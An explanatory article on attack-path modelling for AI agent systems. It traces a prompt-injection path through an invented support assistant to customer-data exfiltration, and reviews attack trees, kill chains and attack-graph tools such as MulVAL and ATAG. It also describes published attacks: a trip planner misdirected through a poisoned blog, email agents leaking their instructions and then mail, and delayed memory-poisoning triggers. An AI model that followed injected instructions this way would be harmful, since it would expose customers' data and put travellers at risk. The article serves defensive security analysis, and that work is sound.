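# Attack-path modelling for AI systems across security teams

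## What an attack path is and which teams it crosses

An attack path is an ordered set of attacker steps in which each step's result makes the next one possible. Attack-path modelling means working out these paths in advance from a description of a system, so that its owners can block them or at least notice an attacker on the way. Researchers have published methods for computer networks since the 1990s. Companies now need the same analysis for systems built around a language model, where a path may begin with a piece of text and end with customer records on someone else's server. In these systems, separate teams usually look after the model, the accounts and the network.

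### One path through a support assistant

A company might have a customer-support assistant that reads tickets from customers and strangers, looks up the customer in a database, and drafts a reply. It can also send data to a short list of approved outside addresses, including a file-sharing site for attachments. The assistant is an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, in this case a database query and a sending function. It reaches the database through a service account, an identity that belongs to a piece of software and has its own credentials and permissions.

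Anyone who can submit a ticket can attempt prompt injection, which means placing text where a language model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that this works because the operator's instructions and the outside document end up in one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and the model cannot reliably prioritise instructions by their source. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also mixes trusted and untrusted text. He complains that developers confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into saying something embarrassing, and so dismiss it as not their problem. His "trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. The support assistant has all three, each for a sound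 business reason.

One path through it runs as follows.

1. An outsider submits a ticket that contains instructions for the model.
2. The model reads the ticket in order to draft a reply, and follows the instructions.
3. The assistant queries the database through the service account, whose permissions cover every customer and not only the one who wrote the ticket.
4. The assistant sends the records to the file-sharing site, where the attacker also has an account.

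Steps 2 to 4 each depend on a weakness, meaning a flaw, setting or permission that an attacker can exploit. Only the weakness in step 2 is specific to AI. The other two, an account with too many permissions and a loose outbound rule, are familiar problems to any administrator.

A control is a measure that blocks or limits a step. If the service account could return only the record of the person who wrote the ticket, step 3 would yield almost nothing. If the outbound rule allowed access only to the company's own folder on the file-sharing site, step 4 would fail. Detection is the set of records and alerts that defenders use to notice a step, such as an alert when a single ticket leads to queries about hundreds of customers. Incident response means judging that alert, containing the attack, repairing the damage and telling those affected. Here somebody would have to decide whether the queries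 were a fault or a theft, switch off the assistant or its account, and find out whose records had left the company. Much of that work depends on other people's preparations, which is presumably why NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in announcing its revised guidance that organisations should integrate incident response across their operations.

The path is invented, but practitioners describe very similar ones. In InfoQ's panel discussion *Security in the Machine Age*, the consultant Sabri Allani says attackers can hide instructions in ticket descriptions, among other places, and that one possible result is data being sent out through approved connectors. His main concern is that nothing looks wrong, because the agent uses authorised tools, under an approved identity, for operations that resemble its normal work. This is his judgement, given without figures, but it explains why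 a path like this could get past alerts designed to detect malicious software.

Step 2 will not succeed every time. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, generative systems can produce different outcomes from one trial to the next, so defenders can give only statistical assurances. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a given attack works against a given model or system. Even a low rate can leave a large risk if an attacker can keep trying. Willison is scornful of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks. If an attacker submits twenty tickets and each has an independent 5% chance of getting past such a filter, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are rarely independent. Near-copies of one ticket will tend to fail together, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do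 better than the formula suggests.

### Who runs and who watches each part

Companies divide the work differently, and in a small one a single person may hold several of these jobs. For the support assistant, a fairly typical division among security functions (kinds of security work with their own staff, data and duties) and the engineering teams beside them would be this:

| Team | Its part of the example | What it normally sees |
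|---|---|---|
| Application | Ticket system and customer database | Tickets, and database queries under the service account's name |
| AI engineering | The model, its standing instructions and its tools | Prompts, model outputs and calls to tools |
| Identity | The service account | Which accounts exist, what they may do and when they log in |
| Network | The list of approved outside addresses | Destinations and volumes of traffic, seldom the contents |
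| Detection | Alert rules | Whatever records the other teams forward |
| Incident response | Nothing until an alert arrives | The alert, and such records as still exist |
| Red team | Attacks on the system with its owner's permission | Whatever the agreed scope of the exercise lets it reach |

The path enters through the application team's ticket system and passes to the model, which AI engineering runs. It then goes through an account that the identity team manages and leaves by a route that the network team approved. Each move from one of these to the next is a cross-team step, in which the path leaves the area one team can see and enters another's.

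### Why a list of weaknesses falls short

Security staff work largely from lists of weaknesses found by scanners and hired testers. Someone ranks the entries by severity, and engineers start with the most severe. Many organisations rank them using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the scale was designed for individual vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses in particular products, and describes its own advice on chains of vulnerabilities as "not a formal metric".

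The guide gives an example of how a chain changes a rating. Vulnerability A has a high impact, but an attacker needs an ordinary account on the machine to exploit it. Vulnerability B has a low direct impact, but a remote stranger can exploit it if a user on the machine unwittingly cooperates. B lets the stranger run code as a local user, which is the access A requires. A remote stranger can therefore do serious harm by using the two together, which neither vulnerability's entry on the list shows. The guide allows an analyst to describe the chain with B's ease of access and A's impact.

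Another of FIRST's rules, which matters more for the division between teams, is that an analyst should count only the impact that he or she is confident an attacker can achieve. If a flaw in a web server discloses the administrator's password to a remote stranger, the analyst, who doesn't know whether the stranger can reach a login page, scores only a loss of confidentiality. This is sensible for a score that has to serve every user of a product. Within a particular company, though, somebody does know whether the login page is reachable, and probably nobody combines that knowledge with the score.

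A list of vulnerabilities can include some context. FIRST urges organisations to combine scan results with records of how important and how exposed each machine is, and version 4 of the scale rates harm to neighbouring systems separately from harm to the vulnerable one. Context can also mislead. The guide lets an analyst lower the score of a system on a protected network, in its example from 5.1 to 4.9, but the reduction is not justified if the attacker's previous step ended inside that network.

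Suppose three teams review the support assistant and each reports one minor finding. The AI engineering team finds that the model sometimes follows instructions written in tickets, and rates this minor because the worst result seems to be a silly reply. The identity team finds that the service account can read every customer's record, and rates this minor because only the assistant uses the account and it looks up only the customer who wrote in. The network team finds that anyone can open an account at the file-sharing site, which matters little if the assistant sends only attachments there. Each team's reasoning holds only without the other two findings, and the three findings together form the attack path described above.

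Network security researchers have long complained that lists of individual vulnerabilities miss the attacks that combine them. Phillips and Swiler (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, observed that scanners gave administrators a set of items to fix but did not identify linked attacks that might do more harm than single ones. Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, wrote that nobody can determine the security of a network by counting its vulnerabilities. Janse van Rensburg (2018), in *Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs on Computer Networks*, describes attackers who combine "seemingly inconsequential vulnerabilities" into damaging attacks. These arguments are sound, and small constructed networks are enough to show that minor findings can combine, but they cannot show how often this happens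 in working systems.

The best-known version of this complaint is Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* (2015). A graph here is a set of points with connections between them. In a company's network, the connections are relations of trust, defined by who administers which machine and who logs in where. In the article's example, an attacker takes over a server that hundreds of people use and steals their credentials as they log in. Two of those people administer two workstations. Two other people use those workstations and also administer the company's most valuable machine. That machine is therefore only as safe as the shared server, but an inventory with a row for each machine would not show the connections between them.

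### Trees, graphs, kill chains and catalogues

Analysts have several ways of describing an attack from the attacker's side, and each serves a different question. An attack tree is for asking which way of reaching a given goal is easiest. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the goal at the root, for example opening a safe, and the ways of achieving it on the branches below. Some branches are alternatives (OR): pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination. Others are joint requirements (AND): to overhear the combination, a thief must listen in and must also get the owner to say it aloud. The analyst assigns a value to each lowest branch and works upwards. If the values are costs, the rules are

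- cost of an OR node = the smallest cost among its branches
- cost of an AND node = the sum of the costs of its branches

and the figure at the root is the price of the cheapest attack. In Schneier's illustration, with made-up prices, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. The owner raises that person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000. The price at the root rises only to $60,000, because threatening the person has become the cheaper course. A control is worth the difference between the path it closes and the next best one, which is hard to see without drawing both.

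For the support assistant, the root would be "an outsider holds our customers' records". Beneath it, one AND node would join the injected ticket, the over-broad query and the open outside address. Schneier advises anyone who draws a tree to have someone else add the branches they missed, and to repeat this over months if necessary. He also notes that a specialist can give colleagues just the value at the root of a finished tree, without the details. This is convenient between teams, but it works only if the specialist's tree already includes the branch that the colleagues' system makes possible.

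Attack trees have trouble representing attackers who return to a machine they have already reached. Phillips and Swiler made this criticism of fault trees, a close relative from reliability engineering, which cannot represent an intruder who moves from one machine to two others and then returns to the first with higher privileges. They proposed an attack graph, a data structure that holds all the attack paths a model of the system allows. In their graph, each point is a state of the attack (which machines the intruder has reached, and with what privileges) and each connection is an action that changes the state. They build it from generic attack steps, a description of the particular network and a profile of the attacker's abilities. The graph then shows which combinations of steps the system, as configured, leaves open to that attacker.

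Singhal and Ou give a small example in which a firewall separates a workstation from a file server and a database server. Three paths lead from the workstation to full control of the database server, two through the file server and one direct. If the administrator blocks one service to the file server, one path disappears, and blocking a second service removes another, but the direct path remains. All three paths end with the same flaw on the database server, so fixing it would prevent an intruder from gaining full control through any of them.

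A kill chain describes an attack as a fixed series of stages from entry to goal, and defenders use it to ask how far an attacker has got and what they could do at each stage. The phrase comes from military targeting. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it to intrusions at Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer. They distinguish seven stages:

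1. reconnaissance, the choice and study of a target
2. weaponization, the preparation of a malicious file
3. delivery of the file
4. exploitation, when the attacker's code first runs
5. installation of a lasting way in
6. command and control, a channel back to the attacker
7. actions on objectives, usually theft of data

They match each stage with measures that might detect, deny or disrupt it. Their central claim is that one successful measure at any stage breaks the chain, so attackers have no inherent advantage. This relies on intruders returning with the same tools and meeting defences built from what defenders learned in the last attempt. They also treat the attack as a single sequence of stages. In Singhal and Ou's network, blocking a service to the file server breaks one chain, but the attacker can take another.

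The support assistant fits these stages badly. The ticket counts as delivery and the model following its instructions counts as exploitation, but nobody installs anything, and the attacker needs no channel back because the assistant sends the data out. A defender who relied on alerts at installation and at command and control would get none. The advice on late detection carries over well. Hutchins and colleagues point out that defenders who catch an intrusion at one stage should assume that all the earlier stages succeeded, and must reconstruct them to stop the next attempt earlier. For the assistant, that means tracing an odd outbound transfer back to the query, then to the prompt, then to the ticket, and each of these records may belong to a different team.

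Catalogues of techniques list what attackers are known to do. The best known are ATT&CK, for conventional systems, and ATLAS, for AI systems, both from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The article in Infosecurity Magazine matches ATLAS to the question "what can go wrong?" and warns that a taxonomy is not enough without an understanding of the system being analysed. In the example, a catalogue can name every step, but the analyst has to examine the company's own system to learn that its service account reads the whole customer table.

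### Where the facts lie

Microsoft's 2015 article ends with the hopeful point that defenders can have full information about their own network, whereas attackers have to study it piece by piece. In the case of the support assistant, the company as a whole may have that information, but possibly no single employee does. Connecting step 2 to step 3 requires knowing that the model follows text in tickets, which AI engineering knows, and that the service account can read every record, which the identity team knows. The connection to step 4 requires a further fact from the network team. The information needed for detection is also split. The database log records the name of the service account, which is the same for legitimate and malicious queries, and only the record of the model's tool calls links a query to a ticket.

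People who write about AI security tend to locate the problems at these boundaries. Microsoft's guidance page *Complete AI threat modeling* says failures often occur where components meet, and recommends mapping the real system, including prompts, memory, tools, outside data and the points where a human approves an action. Several of InfoQ's panellists agree; one, Vijay Dilwale, says that in most deployments the risk comes from how the model connects to data, identity and automation. None of them gives a count of such failures. It remains to be shown how much a company gains when its teams combine what they know, and whether the gain justifies the work.

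Evidence about attack paths comes in several forms, which support different conclusions. A formal model calculates the paths that follow from a description of the system, so if the description omits a permission, the model will miss the paths that depend on it. Collections of published attacks show that a technique has worked somewhere, but they are a poor guide to how often attacks happen because researchers publish what is new and what succeeded. Experiments and red-team exercises produce success rates for the model, tools and attackers tested, and these rates may not hold after the next release. Guidance records what experienced people recommend, and surveys record what respondents say they do, but neither tests whether the recommended practice works. Incident reports are the best evidence that somebody has followed a path in a real attack. However, the company that was attacked, or whose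 product was at fault, often writes them and can reconstruct only the steps that were logged.

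## Attack graphs computed for AI agents

An analyst can draw the attack path through the support assistant by hand, because it has one entrance, one database and one way out. A company with forty agents that pass text to one another needs a program to do it. A few researchers have adapted programs for computer networks to AI agents, and these work in much the same way as before. An analyst describes the system and writes down what must be true before and after each kind of attack step, and the program chains the steps together. Most of the difficulty with AI agents is in writing these descriptions and assigning numbers to the finished graph.

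### From snapshots of an attack to single facts

Phillips and Swiler's method can work backwards from the attacker's goal. The analyst names the goal, such as an ordinary user's account on a certain machine, and the program searches a library of templates, each describing a generic attack step, for any that end there. The conditions for each matching step, such as an account on another machine from which users can log in without a password, become the next goals. The search stops when it reaches something the attacker has from the start. Because the program can join the end of one known attack to the middle of another, it can produce a path that nobody has described before. In 1998 this was largely a plan. Phillips and Swiler illustrated it with a password-guessing attack on a small test network, but said they had not yet built a graph of realistic size from even ten or twenty templates.

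Sheyner and colleagues automated the construction of attack graphs with a model checker, in a paper included in a report by Longstaff and Wing (2004), *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. A model checker takes a description of the states a system can be in and a property that should always hold, then looks for a sequence of events that breaks the property. Here the property might be that an intruder never gains administrator rights on a given machine, and a sequence that breaks it is an attack. Sheyner and colleagues wanted all such sequences, so their modified checker finds every state the intruder can reach, then keeps those from which the intruder can still reach the forbidden state, along with the transitions between them. They prove that the resulting graph contains every attack the model allows and only states that are part of an attack. Red teams had been drawing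 these graphs by hand, which Sheyner and colleagues call impractical beyond about a hundred points.

Sheyner and colleagues' example has two machines behind a firewall and an intrusion detection system that watches traffic from outside, but not traffic between the two machines. Some attack steps set off an alarm, some do not, and one has a version that does and a version that does not. They use the model checker to find attacks in which the intruder takes over the database machine without setting off any alarm. The resulting graph contains only undetected paths, so an administrator can see where another sensor would help. This early model includes detection, but crudely, since nobody in it ever responds to an alarm.

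Both methods produce a state graph, in which each point represents everything the attacker holds at one moment. The number of points grows quickly, because each combination of captured machines is a separate point. If an attacker can take over any of 20 machines in any order, the graph has 2²⁰ points, or just over a million. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) cites a test of model checking on five machines and eight exploits (ways of using a weakness). The program took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 points and 68,364 connections.

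Ammann and colleagues propose an attribute graph instead, in which each point is a single fact, such as "the attacker can run commands on machine 3". The 20 machines then need 20 points, and the problem that took two hours needs at most 229, one for each yes-or-no fact in its description. The program marks the facts that are true at the start, applies every exploit whose conditions hold, marks the results as the first layer, and repeats until it finds no new facts. For the support assistant, the first layer would contain "the model follows the outsider's instructions", the next "the outsider can have any customer's record fetched", and the last "the outsider holds the records". In the worst case, the running time grows with the number of exploits multiplied by the square of the number of facts, which is manageable, whereas the number of states can double with each added fact.

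The saving depends on an assumption that Ammann and colleagues call monotonicity, which is that no step takes away something the attacker already has. This is not strictly true when an attacker relays traffic through a machine, because the relay occupies a port that a second relay then can't use. But a clever attacker can switch the port back and forth, so they argue that little is lost by treating it as free. After more than a year of encoding exploits from penetration-testing courses, their laboratory had found none for which the assumption was less plausible. They do not consider an attacker who gets caught.

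The assumption that attackers keep whatever they gain seems less safe for AI agents. If an agent's memory is wiped every night, an instruction planted on Monday will be gone by Tuesday, when the attacker first has a way to make the agent act on it. An attribute graph would still connect the two steps. Incident response is also meant to take away what an attacker has gained. Such a graph is useful for showing what an attacker could reach if nobody intervened, but a company that wants to compare a ten-minute response with a ten-hour one will need a different method.

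Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, turned the approach into logic programming. Their tool takes facts about the network and its known weaknesses, and rules that state how an attacker can combine them. When all the conditions of a rule hold, the program adds the rule's conclusion as a new fact, a derived goal, which may in turn satisfy the conditions of other rules. A rule for the support assistant could look like this, where ":-" stands for "if", the commas stand for "and", and words with a capital letter are variables:

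```
attackerGets(Record) :-
    followsTicketText(Agent),
    canQuery(Agent, Record),
    canSendTo(Agent, Site),
    attackerReads(Site).
```

If all four facts about the assistant match the rule, the program concludes that the attacker gets the record. Another rule, such as one about a dishonest employee, may lead to the same conclusion, and either rule is enough. The graph therefore has AND and OR nodes like an attack tree, but the program draws it and can use the same fact in several places. The four facts would come from at least three teams, and collecting them is itself a problem.

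MulVAL has worked well on ordinary networks. Ou and colleagues report that, once the information has been collected, it analyses networks with thousands of machines in seconds. On a real network with hundreds of users, it found a policy violation caused by software weaknesses, which the administrators then dealt with. One network is a small sample, but most of the later work includes no such result from a working system. MulVAL also needs a good supply of facts. Ou and colleagues thought it essential that the program take in formal bug reports automatically, and it could reason about 84% of the Red Hat Linux bugs in one public collection. No comparable supply of facts exists for language models.

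### How ATAG describes an application

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extended MulVAL to applications in which several AI agents divide a job. An analyst first models the application as a set of facts. These record which agent takes the user's request, which produces the final output, what tools each agent has, which agents pass output directly to each other, which exchange data through shared storage, and which deal with the outside world.

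Gandhi and colleagues found no standard catalogue of weaknesses in language models and started one, with 44 records on 37 model versions, taken from three papers and from attacks they ran themselves. Each record gives the attack, the exact model version, the kind of weakness, the matching technique in MITRE's ATLAS, the tools and permissions involved, the sort of harm, a severity score and, where the source reports one, the attack success rate. They classify the weaknesses using categories from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. One record describes an attack with a 64% success rate that uses a poisoned document in a collection consulted by a small Llama 3 model. Another describes one of their own attacks, which makes OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini disclose its standing instructions, and leaves the success rate blank.

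The database has 44 records for 37 model versions, little more than one per version, and ATAG's rules include a step only if the database has a matching weakness. A model with no published attacks therefore looks the same in the graph as a model that resists attack. If a company replaces an agent's model with a newer version, the paths through that agent disappear from the graph until someone tests the new version and adds a record. An analyst who forgot this could wrongly conclude that the new version had fixed the weaknesses.

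MulVAL then applies rules for AI agents to the facts. Under one rule, an agent is open to prompt injection if it takes the user's input, runs a model with a certain recorded weakness, and does not sanitise that input. Other rules describe how the attack spreads from one agent to the next.

### A trip planner, from facts to goal

The simpler of the two applications in the 2025 paper plans holidays. A city-selection agent extracts the destination, dates and interests from a traveller's request. A research agent searches the web for hotels, sights and restaurants, and an itinerary agent writes the plan. All three run on GPT-4o-mini. In the attack, the request includes a recommendation to consult a travel blog that belongs to the attacker. The research agent visits the blog and picks up hidden instructions, and the itinerary agent then sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose, where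 the traveller might be physically harmed.

MulVAL derives this result in three rounds.

| Derived goal | Facts the rule needs | Earlier goal it needs |
|---|---|---|
| City-selection agent is open to prompt injection | It takes the user's input; it runs GPT-4o-mini; that model has a recorded weakness to malicious links; the agent has no input sanitisation | None |
| Research agent goes beyond its task ("excessive agency") | It receives the city-selection agent's output; it runs GPT-4o-mini; that model has a recorded weakness to malicious outside contacts; the agent can reach the internet | Prompt injection of the city-selection agent |
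| Itinerary agent misinforms the traveller | It produces the final output; it receives the research agent's output; it runs GPT-4o-mini; that model has a recorded weakness to crafted web content | Excessive agency of the research agent |

The graph has eighteen nodes: twelve facts, three rules and three goals. It has only one route, so the attacker can't reach the final goal if any one of the twelve facts stops being true. The method is most useful for showing which changes would block an attack. An engineer who doesn't understand prompt injection can still see that limiting the research agent to a list of known travel sites breaks the path.

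However, none of the twelve facts covers how the attacker's words get into the traveller's request. The rule requires only that the agent takes user input. A traveller might paste in a tip from a forum, but that would be a further step with its own conditions, which the graph assumes has happened. The printed facts also mistakenly give the research agent two names, one where it receives data from the city-selection agent and a shorter one where it reaches the internet. A logic program would treat these as two different agents and, with the facts as printed, would never derive the second goal. The authors probably shortened the name to fit the column, since the graph they show is complete. But a spelling difference like this can remove a path without any error message, and it is an easy mistake to make when several people describe one system.

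The other application answers email. An orchestrator agent assigns work to four others, which fetch messages, sort them into categories, set priorities, and draft and send replies. The attacker first sends an email that causes the sorting agent to include its own instructions in its output, and the drafting agent mails these back. Now knowing how the application works, the attacker sends a second email that leads the drafting agent to search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with extracts. ATAG's graph contains both leaks as goals.

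In Gandhi and colleagues' graph, the data can leak only after the agents' instructions have leaked. Their attacker did proceed in that order, but one who had guessed how the application works, or had read about it, might well go straight to the second email. According to the graph, a company would have prevented the theft of the mail by keeping the instructions secret, but in practice this might only have denied the attacker some useful information.

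Gandhi, Tayouri and colleagues wrote ATAG's rules with their own demonstrated attacks in view, and some of the rules describe little else. This weakens their claim that ATAG is valid because it captured all of those attacks. The case studies show that the notation can express multi-step attacks on agents, but not that it can find an attack nobody had told it about, which is what made Phillips and Swiler's generic steps attractive. Showing that would require more general rules and a test in which somebody computes the graph before trying the attacks. The abstract of the June 2026 version (Gandhi, Tayouri and colleagues, 2026) mentions three applications instead of two, without naming the third. The additional case adds variety, but it would help show that ATAG can find new attacks only if the graph was computed before the attack was known.

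### What happens when the scores are multiplied

ATAG's last module lists the attack paths and ranks them by risk. It starts a path at each rule that needs no earlier goal, then extends it with any rule that uses the goal just reached. If several rules use that goal, it makes a copy of the path for each. Listing paths separately loses some of the attribute graph's compactness, since ten stages with two alternatives at each make 1,024 paths while the graph stays small. Gandhi and colleagues leave larger applications to future work.

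Their scores follow from two calculations.

- Risk entering a rule = the product of the success rates of the weaknesses it needs and the risks of the earlier goals it needs
- Risk of a goal = the risk entering the rule × a score for the rule itself

The risk of the final goal equals the risk of the path. Gandhi and colleagues report no such figure for either application, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose that attacks in the trip planner succeed 60% of the time against the city-selection agent, 50% against the research agent and 80% against the itinerary agent, and that every rule has a score of 1. The path's score is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24.

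That figure is correct if the three steps are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely. Without this assumption, the three rates leave a very wide range. Imagine 100 attempts and ask which ones would succeed at each agent. The research agent falls for 50 of them, so at most 50 can succeed all the way, and exactly 50 will do so if the other two agents fall for those same attempts. At the other extreme, the attempts fail 40 times at the first agent, 50 at the second and 20 at the third. Those are 110 failures, enough to spoil each of the 100 attempts at least once. In general,

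max(0, 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.8 − 2) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(0.6, 0.5, 0.8)

so the joint rate lies anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The score of 0.24 is one point in that range, and nothing in the three separate rates favours it.

There is reason to expect the true joint rate to differ greatly from this estimate. All the agents in both applications run the same model, so wording that misleads one may well mislead the next, which pushes the joint rate up towards 0.5. But each agent also rewrites what it receives into a fixed format before passing it on. If the rewriting removes the attacker's wording, the joint rate could fall close to zero, however easily each agent is misled on its own. Testing the agents separately cannot show which effect is stronger.

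Multiplying the agents' success rates gives exactly the joint rate if testers measure the second rate only on attempts that got past the first agent, and the third only on attempts that got past both. But the success rates in ATAG's database come from separate experiments, in several papers, on different systems. A database of model weaknesses can hardly include rates measured the first way, because those rates apply to one application with its agents in a particular order.

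The scores can be wrong even relative to each other, so the ranking can be wrong too. A two-step path through agents that run unrelated models, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, scores 0.30 and ranks as more urgent than the longer path above. If the steps in the longer path tend to succeed together, its true rate may be near 0.5, and the company will have started with the wrong path.

Phillips and Swiler saw this problem in 1998. They too multiply probabilities along a path, by adding their negative logarithms, so that an ordinary shortest-path program finds the most likely attack. In the example, 0.51 + 0.69 + 0.22 ≈ 1.43, which is −ln 0.24. They state that the method holds only if one can assume independence. They also doubt that estimates will be accurate enough to identify one best path, and advise looking at all the paths close to it. If an attack needs two users' accounts and success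 with one is highly correlated with success with the other, they suggest treating both captures as a single event.

Their suggestion carries over to agents. Where several agents in a row run the same model, testers could attack the whole row and enter one measured rate for it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), a review of published research, cites one such end-to-end figure, a 62.6% success rate for an attack called AgentPoison with less than 1% of the data poisoned. Figures for attacks that pass from agent to agent will be harder to find. The survey counts only five papers that use communication between agents as a way in, whereas 56.8% of the attacks it reviews come through the conversation or the standing instructions, as they would with any chatbot.

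ATAG's arithmetic has another flaw, which would remain even if every step were independent. In the email application, the rule for the data leak requires three earlier goals. Capturing the orchestrator is one of them, and the other two depend on it. The final product therefore includes the orchestrator's risk four times: once directly, once through the sorting of the email, and twice through the leak of instructions. Suppose that an attacker captures the orchestrator in 60% of attempts and that everything after that is certain. The leak then happens in 60% of attempts, because the orchestrator has to be captured only once, but the calculation gives 0.6⁴, or about 13%. A path will look safer than it is when several of its steps depend on the same earlier step, and an orchestrator that every other agent depends on is a typical example of such a step.

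Even a correct calculation would need current data. The database rightly identifies each record partly by exact model version, because a success rate applies to the version tested, with the instructions, tools and filters in place at the time. If a supplier updates a model but keeps its name, the old rate stays in the graph even though the version it describes is no longer in use. The logic does not use success rates in any case, so an attack that works once in a thousand attempts produces the same graph as one that nearly always works, provided both are in the database.

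ATAG also scores individual agents by multiplying a success rate by the likely impact of the agent's capture. It estimates impact by counting the agent's links with other agents, excluding links to the outside world. In the printed description of the email application, the orchestrator and the sorting agent each have four links, and the drafting agent has three. Yet the drafting agent can search the mailbox and send mail to strangers, and both leaks go out through it. The number of links is a defensible rough guide to how far an attack might spread within an application, but it does not measure what the attacker would find there.

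### Planting an instruction and setting it off

Stappen and colleagues (2026) start from harm in *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants*, a study of voice assistants in cars. They criticise lists of AI threats for mixing up how an attack works with what it damages. "Memory poisoning", for example, names a method, and the same method could disclose a driver's location, frighten the driver with false warnings or slant the assistant's recommendations. ATAG's derived goals also mix the two, since they include both prompt injection, a method, and the misinformation it leads to, a result. Stappen and colleagues list harms and attack paths separately, so that an analyst can check each kind of harm against each path. They group the harms by what a victim can lose, using seven categories drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including bodily health, privacy and money.

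Stappen and colleagues model the paths as a graph whose points are either actors, such as a user or an agent, or data sources, such as a mailbox or an agent's long-term memory. Actors can read from a data source, write to it, start a conversation with another actor, or respond in an existing one. They distinguish a poison path, by which malicious data reaches the victim, from a trigger path, by which the attacker gets the victim to take it in. They cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The attacker's email had no effect in the victim's inbox until the victim asked Copilot an innocent question and Copilot retrieved the email along with legitimate documents.

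The cost of a step has three parts:

Cost of a step = cost of passing on the poison + cost of opening a channel + cost of getting the poison read

The program assigns a weight of 0 to a channel that is already open, and a weight of 1 to a reading if the victim checks the data source automatically. Otherwise, it runs a second search for the shortest series of actions that will make the victim read the source. The main search uses these weights to find the poison path with the lowest total weight.

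Suppose each action in the support assistant's attack graph has a weight of 1. A poisoned ticket then has a total weight of 2, one for submitting it and one for the automatic reading. Suppose also that the assistant consults an internal wiki when a customer asks about refunds, and that outsiders can get text into the wiki through a feedback form. An attacker could plant an instruction there and later submit a harmless question about refunds. This path has a total weight of 3, one each for planting the instruction, submitting the question, and reading the wiki page. It takes one more action, but a filter that checks tickets for suspicious instructions would find nothing in the ticket.

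MulVAL's logic could express the same attack as one rule with two conditions, "the page is poisoned" and "the agent reads the page". The separate search draws attention to the second condition, which an analyst can easily forget because an innocent person often fulfils it. Distinguishing the two conditions also helps with detection. *SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on agents, notes that the planting may happen hours or days before the trigger and out of the user's sight. By the time anything looks odd, the record of the planting may be in another team's log or already deleted.

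Stappen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their graph shows that a path exists but not how likely it is, and it treats all connections as equally easy to exploit, although a well-guarded model is harder to inject than a poorly guarded one. A cost of 3 is therefore a count of actions, not an estimate of effort. The method assumes a fixed set of agents, and nobody has yet tested it on production systems. The paper contradicts itself by describing how the tool handles an agent that checks its email automatically and later listing such cases among those the tool excludes. The support assistant reads every ticket automatically, so a company with a similar system would first want to check whether the tool covers it.

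### What a computed graph proves

A formal graph proves that an attacker can reach a goal if the stated facts are true and the rules describe real attack steps. Even when the proof is valid, the attack may fail in practice, because a recorded weakness may not work against a particular agent with its particular instructions. *AgentXploit* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents, therefore treats paths found in source code as candidates rather than proof that anyone can exploit them. An analyst can find out whether a path works by trying it.

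A graph that shows no path is harder to interpret. The system may be safe, or the modeller may have omitted a permission, used two names for one agent, or overlooked a rule. Sheyner and colleagues proved only that their graphs contain every attack the model allows. They also show how to find a minimal set of attack steps whose prevention would guarantee that the intruder fails, but this guarantee, too, covers only attacks the model allows.

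An attack graph for AI agents can rate two controls as equal when one is more reliable in practice. In the trip planner, adding input sanitisation to the city-selection agent removes one of the twelve facts and, with it, the whole attack. Restricting the research agent to approved sites does the same. The site restriction holds every time if the network enforces it, but input sanitisation is a filter, which a persistent attacker may eventually get past. MulVAL's yes-or-no facts suit permissions and connections, which either exist or do not, but they represent a model's resistance to persuasion badly. A company that uses such a graph to choose its controls should keep the attack path in the graph and record a filter as a lower success rate for the attack.

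## Joining the partial maps that different teams hold

A program such as MulVAL can find the path through the support assistant almost at once, once someone has given it facts from at least three teams. Collecting those facts in a compatible form is largely clerical work. The result is a joined graph, an attack graph that combines several teams' partial descriptions of the system.

### Three maps and a missing link

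Suppose three teams each map what they know. The application team's map shows text from outsiders entering the ticket system and reaching an assistant, Ticket Helper. The identity team's map shows an account, svc-crm-07, that can read the whole customer table. The network team's map shows a server, app-14, that can send data to the approved outside addresses, including the file-sharing site.

None of these maps contains the whole attack path. The application team's map stops at the assistant, the identity team's starts with an account that no outsider can log in to, and the network team's starts at a server with no obvious secrets on it. The three maps can't be joined as they are because they have no point in common. The missing connection is in AI engineering's installation settings for the assistant, which show that Ticket Helper runs on app-14 and logs in as svc-crm-07.

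To find the path, the company would work through five tasks.

1. The teams agree on one permanent name for each agent, account, machine and data store, and keep a list of the other names in use.
2. Each team labels every connection on its map with an owner who can confirm or change it, the source of the information, and a date.
3. A program replaces the local names with the agreed ones and merges the maps.
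4. The program searches for paths from anything a stranger can reach to anything the company wants to protect.
5. For each cross-team step on a path, the owners on both sides check that the step works today.

For the support assistant, the merged records would look like this:

| From | To | Why the connection exists | Owner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Model's input | The assistant reads every ticket | Application | Ticket system settings |
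| Model's input | Assistant's actions | The model sometimes follows instructions in tickets | AI engineering | Test results |
| Assistant | Service account | The assistant logs in with the account's credentials | AI engineering | Installation settings |
| Service account | Customer table | The account can read every row | Identity | Export of permissions |
| Assistant | File-sharing site | The site is on the approved list | Network | Outbound rules |
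| File-sharing site | Outsider | Anyone can open an account there | Network | Trial account |

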